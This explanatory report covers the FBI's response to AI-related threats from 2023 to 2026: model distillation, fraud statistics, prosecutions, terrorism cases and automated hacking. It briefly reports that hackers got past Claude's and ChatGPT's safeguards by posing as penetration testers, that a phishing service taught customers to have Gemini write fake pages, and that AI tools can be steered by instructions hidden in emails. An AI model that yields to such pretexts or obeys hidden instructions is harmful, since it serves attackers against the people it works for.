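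In February, Anthropic had reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google had described an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Account records like these are good evidence that someone was collecting answers in bulk. It is harder to show how much the answers improved a particular Chinese model, since that depends on what happened inside the company that trained it.

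The agencies said DeepSeek's campaign had contributed to the training of V3 and R1, and listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among its sources. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, well before either American model existed, so those two models could have contributed only to later versions. The original releases, which made DeepSeek famous, would have had to draw on older models such as GPT-4.

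The agencies' weakest claim is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld pointed out that they offered no direct evidence that Beijing had ordered or coordinated the campaigns. The espionage counts against Ding failed for lack of the same kind of evidence.

In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). They were right about that, and the agencies accept that distillation has legitimate uses, but the defence does not address the false accounts and hidden traffic. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

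#### Whether the officials foresaw it

The reports of the July 2023 briefing do not describe distillation. The officials spoke of hacking, recruitment, investment and nontraditional collectors, all of which target a company's files or people. They also mentioned privacy attacks, which are the closest to distillation but extract a model's training data rather than its abilities.

The officials could have anticipated this, because in March 2023 Stanford researchers had trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600, and published the result as Alpaca. The officials were right that Chinese developers wanted what American laboratories had, but they did not mention that a developer could get much of it by paying to use a model and training on its outputs. A company that followed their warning would have guarded its weights and vetted its staff, but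 would not have stopped customers from doing this.

### Outreach to companies and universities

The FBI's advice became more practical within three months of the call. On 17 October 2023 Wray hosted the security chiefs of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, at Stanford University. It was their first public appearance together. They published five principles for technology start-ups, advising them to vet investors and partners and to manage security risks when hiring and expanding abroad.

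In November 2023, the bureau joined British, American and other agencies in issuing *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. In April 2024 it co-signed *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which told organisations to store model weights in isolation and limit access to them. The guidance was mainly for organisations running AI that others had built, so it was less useful to the laboratories with the most valuable weights. *AI Data Security* (2025) dealt with corrupted training data, the tampering that officials had worried about on the call.

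The distillation advisory is the most detailed of these documents, and in it the agencies ask the most of AI companies. They want companies to detect suspicious accounts and share what they find with one another and with cloud providers. They also recommend quietly giving worse answers to suspected distillers, who would otherwise notice and switch accounts. A company could easily mistake a large honest customer for a distiller, and that customer would not know why its results had got worse. According to SecureWorld, the agencies did not say who would organise information sharing between competitors or what legal protection the companies would have.

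The FBI makes broader promises in its September 2026 cyber strategy. Field offices are to build direct relationships with local businesses before a crisis, and the bureau wants to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners from days to hours, and then to minutes. It will bring company security chiefs to its headquarters for training and hold regional summits for executives. The strategy includes one programme for defence contractors with security clearances and another for owners of critical infrastructure, but none specifically for AI developers.

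The strategy includes less for universities than for companies. It lists research institutions among the targets of foreign theft, and academics can take part in an existing alliance against cybercrime, but it sets out no programme for campuses. It covers only the Cyber Division, so the counterintelligence side of the bureau may be doing more. Still, the FBI seems to offer advice to companies and little to universities, much as it did in 2023.

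The Ding and OpenAI cases suggest that the main obstacle arises before the FBI hears of an incident. Agents acted within a day of Google's call, but Google had closed its first inquiry without finding the theft, and OpenAI decided on its own that its intruder was not a matter for the FBI. Faster warnings from the bureau will not help when a company has not noticed an incident or chooses not to report it.

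### Suspicion of Chinese researchers

Critics object that warnings about students, scientists and unwitting collectors can make every Chinese researcher look like a suspect. They base this objection largely on the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics alleged only a failure to disclose Chinese funding or positions, not spying. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

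The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said he had found no sign that bias drove the cases, but conceded that grouping them under that name had created a harmful perception of bias. *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, in which 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. An association of Asian American scholars ran the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

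The argument came up again at a hearing of the House Select Committee on China in June 2026. John Yang, president of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, called for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, made the security case, describing a coordinated Chinese effort that combines hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and commercial investment (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). If Shedd is right, investigators cannot ignore universities or lawful business deals, because the effort uses both.

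The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Yang's side accepted that Beijing's campaigns need to be checked, and the prosecutor in the Ding trial told jurors that "it is not a crime to want to help China succeed". Conduct such as bulk uploads, a false reference and a second job gave Ding away, and a company could look for all of these without considering anyone's origin. Broad suspicion can also weaken security, because nearly half of the world's leading AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and those it drives out of American laboratories may go to Chinese ones.

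### The 2024 election and the Foreign Influence Task Force

The officials had also worried that adversaries would use AI to interfere in the 2024 presidential election, and some did, with modest results. In July 2024 the Justice Department disrupted a Russian network of 968 fake accounts on X. Its operators had used AI to invent American personas and write their posts. That September ODNI said Russia had produced more AI content about the election than any other country. Iran had used AI to write posts and fake news articles. China was using it to spread divisive messages about American politics, but not to favour a particular election result.

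Intelligence officials concluded that AI had made foreign influence campaigns faster and more convincing but had not transformed them. They thought a state would need to bypass the safeguards on commercial tools, or develop its own advanced models, before AI content posed a greater threat. This partly supports the link that officials drew in 2023 between acquiring technology and influencing voters. But the operations exposed in 2024 did not depend on any known theft from an American laboratory.

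The FBI has disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force, the unit responsible for countering such campaigns. Wray set it up in 2017, after Russia interfered in the 2016 election, and it passed leads about foreign accounts to social media companies. Republican critics accused the bureau of using those contacts to suppress lawful speech. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the task force in February 2025, saying this would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of further "weaponization". In its 2026 strategy, the FBI still commits to protecting election systems, campaigns and officials from foreign hackers, but it makes no such commitment about foreign propaganda, whether or not it is made with AI.

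## Criminal and terrorist use of AI since the briefing

FBI officials told reporters in July 2023 that ordinary crime made up most of their AI cases, but they gave no figures. The bureau had none to publish until 2026, when its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) reported that 22,364 of the complaints it received in 2025 mentioned AI. Losses in those complaints totaled about $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses reported to IC3 that year.

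### Fraud and impersonation

In December 2024, IC3 issued the FBI alert *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024). Much of the alert matches the officials' list of ransom demands, bank fraud and fake websites. It adds that criminals used cloned voices to get into bank accounts, and that some fraudulent websites had chatbots that steered visitors towards malicious links.

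Officials at the 2023 briefing had mentioned securities fraud without giving an example. The alert gave one, describing criminals making images for use in market manipulation. It still cited no cases or numbers, and it offered its list as examples of how criminals "may use" the technology.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April, using texts and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the recipients were current or former officials. The impostors built rapport, then sent a link that gave them access to the victim's personal accounts, where they found contacts to target next.

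Seven months later, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) moved the start of this activity back by about two years, to 2023, and added White House staff, Cabinet members and members of Congress to the people impersonated. The impostors told some victims that they were being considered for a company board or might meet the president. They asked for passport copies, money transfers, introductions to other people and the codes that protect messaging accounts.

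In most cases the first contact was a text message, so the scheme did not depend entirely on AI. Neither alert gives the number of victims or the number who heard a cloned voice.

The 2024 alert and the 2025 alerts advise families to agree on a secret word, which works however good the fake is. They also advise people to look for distorted hands and unnatural movements. That advice was already becoming outdated in May 2025, when the alert that repeated it also said that AI content was often difficult to identify.

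### What IC3 counted in 2025

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count AI-related complaints. They made up 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, so they accounted for a larger share of the $20.877 billion in total losses. People aged 60 or over lost $352 million of the AI-related losses.

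| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
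| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Malware | 42 | $1.2 million | 6.4% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Scammers use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and make videos in which celebrities or chief executives appear to endorse the investment. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. Victims lost a little over $5 million to calls that imitate a relative in distress, the most familiar use of voice cloning.

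These figures depend on what victims wrote. IC3 applies the label "AI related" when a complaint contains any reference to AI, so someone who lost money to a bogus "AI trading" company could be counted even if the fraudsters used no AI. Such schemes are investment fraud, so the investment fraud figure, the largest in the table, is the most open to this error. IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate", which may remove some of the mistakes.

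The count also misses victims who never complain to IC3 and those who do not realise that AI was involved, which is more likely when the fake is convincing. A company whose files have been locked by malware, for example, can rarely tell whether a chatbot helped to write the code. Financial loss is also a poor measure of some crimes, such as sextortion. IC3 received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025, but the report does not include a count of those involving fabricated images, the subject of IC3's June 2023 alert.

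Investment fraud cost more than $8 billion, but complaints mentioning AI covered only $632 million of it. The FBI argues from this gap that many victims do not know how far AI was involved. That may be right, but the gap does not prove it, because it would also appear if most investment fraudsters had not used AI.

The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. The listed complaints add up to about 13,500, leaving about 8,900 AI-related complaints and $95 million in losses uncategorized. The figures do not yet show a trend, because IC3 did not label complaints as AI-related before 2025 and has no earlier figure for comparison. GovTech's *The FBI Is Now Tracking AI Scams, and the Losses Are Huge* nonetheless attributes to the report a statement that AI losses are rising.

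### The Outsider Enterprise phishing platform

The best test of the officials' claim about AI-generated websites is Outsider Enterprise, a China-based service that sold tools for making fake websites. The FBI, Google and the telecoms company Lumen disrupted it in June 2026.

Customers subscribed through the messaging app Telegram for as little as $88 a week and could set up a false bank, toll or delivery page within minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *FBI and Google dismantle Chinese phishing service*. They then sent links by text message. ThaiCERT's *FBI Partners with Private Sector to Disrupt Large-Scale AI-Powered Phishing Platform* (2026) reported that Google counted more than 9,000 fake sites and over a million malicious web addresses. The FBI linked the platform to about 3.87 million stolen payment cards and an estimated $1.9 billion in losses since July 2023, the month of the briefing.

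AI's part in this is harder to establish. In a civil lawsuit, Google alleged that the operators gave subscribers tutorials on getting Google's Gemini chatbot to write the code for fake pages. But the service also supplied more than 290 ready-made templates, according to Particle News' *Google and FBI move to dismantle Outsider Enterprise after AI-fueled phishing surge*. Customers could use these without a chatbot. The $1.9 billion estimate therefore covers victims' losses from the whole platform, and nobody has published the share that came from pages written with AI.

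The sites also differed from the ones the officials had described, which drew followers with generated content and infected visitors with malware. Outsider's pages copied well-known brands and collected whatever visitors typed in. The case supports the broader claim that people without technical skill could run convincing fake websites and that some had AI to help them, but it is weak evidence for the particular kind of site the FBI said it was seeing.

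It also shows how much IC3's count could leave out. Someone who entered a card number on a fake toll page had no reason to suspect AI and would probably have reported ordinary phishing. IC3 recorded only $10.3 million in AI-related phishing losses for 2025.

The authorities seized domains, servers, Telegram accounts and about $100,000 in digital assets. The $100,000 is a tiny fraction of the estimated losses, though most of the stolen money would have gone to the platform's customers rather than its operators.

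### The first prosecutions

At least one AI-related FBI case had already gone to court by July 2023, when The Record reported an official as saying that the bureau had brought none. In May 2023 a federal jury in Charlotte, North Carolina, convicted David Tatum, a child psychiatrist, of offences involving child sexual abuse material after an FBI investigation. The trial evidence showed that he had secretly recorded a minor and used a web-based AI application to turn pictures of clothed children into sexual images. A judge sentenced him to 40 years that November. The charges did not depend on AI, which may be why the official did not count the case.

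In May 2024, federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Steven Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children, which they said he had made with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. It was one of the first federal prosecutions over images generated entirely by AI. In February 2025 the judge dismissed the possession charge, ruling that the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene images at home when they show no real child. The other charges stood, and the government appealed. The case supports the officials' worry about models that run without a company's supervision, and it also raised a legal problem they had not mentioned.

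In an early fraud case, federal prosecutors in New York accused the musician Michael Smith in September 2024 of collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having automated accounts play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. The alleged victims were streaming services and the artists who shared the royalty pool with him.

### Terrorism and explosives

In 2023, the officials said that some people had obtained instructions for explosives from AI models, but they had not linked any of these cases to an attack. In 2025, investigators linked two such cases to attacks.

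On 1 January Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called this a "game-changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

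The police did not show that Livelsberger needed the help. He was an experienced soldier, and if OpenAI's account is right, public information would have served him just as well. The case is also a doubtful example of terrorism, since the FBI agent in charge said it appeared to be a suicide.

In the FBI's view, the second case was clearly terrorism. On 17 May Guy Bartkus set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. According to a criminal complaint that prosecutors made public in June, records from an AI chat application showed that he had asked it about explosives. The complaint was mainly about another man, Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of sending Bartkus large quantities of explosive material and staying at his home for about two weeks before the attack. Park's alleged help probably mattered more than the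 chatbot's. He died in custody later in June, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

Both men did what the officials had warned about, but neither case shows that AI made an attack possible or more destructive. A chatbot may have saved them time, but investigators probably can't measure that, because they would need to know what each man would have done without one.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, backed by a large group of governments, noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. It left open how much the practical difficulty of making such weapons still hinders people.

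#### Extremists and cybercriminals compared

Outside these two cases, extremists have mostly used AI for translation and propaganda. In *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), Neves (2026) found that extremists remain "significantly behind" cybercriminals in the sophistication and scale of their AI use. Neves works for Moonshot, a company that monitors extremism online and is unrelated to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

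The article's main example of criminal use is the theft of hundreds of millions of Mexican government records, which came to light in February 2026. A small group of hackers with limited skill and no state backing used Claude and ChatGPT to find weaknesses, get past defences and build tools. They got round the models' safeguards by claiming to be penetration testers, who are hired to attack an organisation's systems and report the flaws. The theft supports the FBI's 2023 claim about inexperienced hackers much more strongly than the ChatGPT malware Wray had described.

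Extremists are nonetheless learning to use AI. In June 2025 Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan told its supporters that AI was a morally neutral tool and advised them which products to use. Islamic State supporters elsewhere have asked one another about chatbots without safeguards. American "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority over them, have shared prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

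Neves expects the gap to narrow because some people are involved in both cybercrime and extremism. The Com, a loose online network, includes hackers as well as groups that extort children and encourage violence, and people in it have advertised AI tools for finding a victim's home address or controlling malware. The adverts show that someone is trying to sell to extremists, but they are weaker evidence that the tools work or that many people have bought them, because sellers on criminal forums have an incentive to exaggerate.

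### Hacking in 2026

The FBI's account of AI in hacking changed within five months. In July 2026 Todd Hemmen, a deputy assistant director, discussed Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system. The government had restricted the model's export in June and lifted the controls after a review of its safeguards. Hemmen expected adversaries to use such abilities but said the bureau had not yet seen them "operationalized at scale", according to FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic's Mythos as a law enforcement challenge*.

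Hemmen also said that detectives have more suspects to consider as more people get access to capable tools. When few people could carry out a sophisticated break-in, the method narrowed the list of suspects. Only a group approved by the government could use Mythos 5, but Anthropic sold a model based on the same technology worldwide.

#### ARTEX and Countershift

ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI to carry out penetration tests, appeared the same month. Hackers were abusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup, a security news site summarising The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November. As Skinner reported, the bureau said various hackers had used ARTEX since at least August against targets including banks, hospitals, energy companies, semiconductor firms and governments.

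The code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October, with little apparent effect. A search of internet data from June to late November found 8,427 exposed control panels for the tool, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total is not a count of attackers. Still, it suggests that people keep using copies after the original is removed, as with open-weight models.

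On 30 November the FBI began Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves. It involves all 55 of the bureau's field offices and runs until 1 March 2027. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) reported that the campaign is open to large companies, small shops, utilities, banks, police departments and local governments. It covers six areas, including using AI to stop automated break-ins, checking software updates for malicious code, and catching impostors who apply for remote jobs to get inside a company. The FBI also promises faster contact with its cyber teams during an attack, an aim of its September strategy.

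Jones (2026), in *FBI rolls out Countershift program in response to surge in AI-enabled attacks*, described attacks moving faster than most security teams could block them. Even when each step of such an attack is familiar, a defence that waits for a person to read an alert and decide what to do may come too late.

#### The warning of 5 December

The FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to all such tools on 5 December. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes "largely automated" campaigns against organisations around the world since at least October. The software looks for exposed systems, tries to get in, changes its approach when a request fails, and uses any passwords it finds to get further in and take data. It often succeeds by exploiting a combination of small mistakes in how an organisation has set up its systems.

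"Super intelligence" in the title is the US government's new name for AI. It does not mean that hackers have a system cleverer than any human, which is how AI researchers usually use the term. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which made "Super Intelligence" and "SI" the preferred terms in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that December that some agencies still used "AI". Anyone searching for the FBI's recent warnings therefore needs to try both terms.

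People still pick the targets and supervise the automated attacks, ThreatRoundup noted. The attacks also do not clearly fulfil Hemmen's prediction about AI that discovers unknown flaws in software, because the December notice mostly concerns known kinds of weakness, such as badly configured systems and stolen or guessed passwords. By then, according to the FBI, attackers were automating ordinary break-ins at scale.

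The notice does not identify the victims or the attackers, and it announces no arrests or charges. It gives no number of incidents, so "scale" is the bureau's own description. Without knowing who the attackers were, outsiders cannot tell whether AI mainly helped beginners, experienced criminals or foreign states. The officials had also left that question open in 2023.

The December warning is still easier to check than anything the officials said on the call. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the warning lists 102 internet addresses connected with the attacks. Organisations can search their own records for these addresses, though the FBI cautioned that some may since have passed to innocent users. CISA had also said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state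 and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, and its casework supports the FBI's account.

Because the attacks are fast, the FBI advises organisations to let their systems disable stolen passwords and isolate infected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. But if an organisation's own AI tool reads emails or invoices from outside, it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them, so the FBI says a person should approve any payment or change to records that the tool proposes.
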